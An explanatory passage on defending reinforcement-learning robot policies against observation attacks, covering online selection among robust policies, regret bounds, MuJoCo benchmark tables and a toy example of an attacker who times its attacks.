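During deployment, every policy starts with the same probability of being chosen. Because the robot sees only the return of the policy it used, it divides that return by the probability of having chosen the policy before updating the probabilities, so that rarely used policies get fair credit. With $K$ policies, $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, and rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the guarantee is

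$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]}{T}\;\le\;2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}+\text{optimality gap}$$

The first term shrinks slowly. Bringing it down to 5% of the largest possible return takes about 12,900 episodes with five policies, or 5,300 with three. A larger set of policies can reduce the gap but takes longer to search.

Some tasks need a very large set of policies to close the gap. Liu and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and $H$ steps in which any set of fewer than $2^H$ policies has a gap of at least a quarter of the maximum reward for one step. For 20 steps, $2^H$ is about a million. But a gap of that size is only 1.25% of the most the robot could earn, so the result doesn't rule out a small set that performs nearly as well.

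### What the policy set achieved

In the MuJoCo experiments, three policies were enough to beat the older methods, and seven did better than the five Liu and colleagues used for their main results. To test whether the gains came from the new policies or the online choice, they also applied the same online choice to three existing robust policies. Each cell gives the nominal return, then the lowest return across four attacks.

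| | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WocaR alone | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 3,164 |
| Three older policies, online choice | 3,624 / 2,442 | 4,193 / 3,158 | 6,294 / 4,328 | 5,617 / 3,246 |
| PROTECTED | 3,652 / 2,526 | 6,319 / 5,803 | 7,095 / 4,411 | 5,769 / 4,312 |

Choosing among policies online added little when the policies came from older methods, so most of PROTECTED's advantage came from its new policies. The advantage was largest on Walker2d, although another table in the paper gives 4,239 instead of 5,803 for the same attack. On Hopper, the differences are small compared with the variation between episodes.

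PROTECTED's scores come after up to 800 episodes of adaptation, but Belaire and colleagues found that much of the benefit arrived far sooner. This table gives their nominal returns, then the returns under PA-AD:

| Episodes to adapt | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,573 / 2,210 | 5,019 / 4,480 | 4,777 / 2,331 | 4,620 / 3,103 |
| 10 | 3,691 / 3,221 | 6,001 / 5,520 | 5,722 / 4,522 | 4,747 / 4,186 |

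Ten episodes nearly doubled the return under attack on HalfCheetah and raised it by 23% to 46% on the other robots. But on Ant, the nominal return stayed 16% below that of standard PPO, and on Walker2d, the return under a different attack fell from 3,887 to 3,410.

Training five policies took 7.5 million steps on most of the robots, three times as many as training the first policy alone. It also took about twice as long as earlier robust methods. Sun and colleagues think the approach requires too much computation for policies that use images unless someone adapts it.

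### An attacker who waits

Even ten episodes are too many if the robot falls into the ravine during the first one. Many such failures can also occur when regret is low, because regret compares only total returns.

Suppose the bridge robot can cross or take the detour. For simplicity, it learns after every trip what both routes would have returned, and it always takes the route with the higher total so far. An attacker does nothing for 400 trips, which gives crossing a lead of 1,200 points. Each attacked crossing then reduces the lead by 17, so the robot falls 71 times before it changes route. Its regret at that point is only 7, because its earlier gains offset nearly all the losses from the falls.

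PROTECTED chooses more randomly than this robot, but its guarantee doesn't rule out the same outcome. Liu and colleagues tested attackers that switched on and off at regular intervals or at random, and PROTECTED averaged more reward than the older methods on Ant. Those attackers didn't time their attacks to the robot's growing confidence.

Giving less weight to old results makes the robot react faster. If the bridge robot multiplies its past totals by 0.95 after each trip, crossing can never lead the detour by more than 60 points, and the robot changes route after four falls. But the falls also lose weight quickly. After five quiet trips crossing scores higher again, so the attacker can cause one fall in every six trips. The robot then averages about 4.2 per trip, while always taking the detour would return 7.

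*Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning* (Panda and Guo, 2025) uses this kind of forgetting to switch a simulated drone between a standard policy and several robust ones. The method, discounted Thompson sampling, keeps a range of plausible success rates for each policy, draws one value from each range, and uses the policy with the highest draw. The range widens for policies the drone hasn't used recently, so it tries them again. For $K$ policies and $M$ changes in the attack over $T$ steps, total regret grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{KMT\log T}$. Panda and Guo report shorter flights and fewer conflicts with other aircraft than with fixed robust policies.

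The drone's feedback would be hard to obtain in real use. It scores each policy by how little the attack changes the policy's estimated values, without waiting for a crash or a completed flight. This requires comparing attacked observations with correct ones, which a drone receiving false position signals doesn't have. Panda and Guo also offer a proof that return keeps improving under unfamiliar attacks, but the proof differentiates both sides of an inequality, which isn't valid in general.

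If even one failure is unacceptable, the designer can leave out any policy that might cause one. In the bridge example, if the set contains only the detour and a trusted sensor check, the robot never falls, however the attacker times its attacks. Choosing between the two online can then bring the nominal return close to 9.8. The remaining loss of 0.2 comes from never crossing unchecked.
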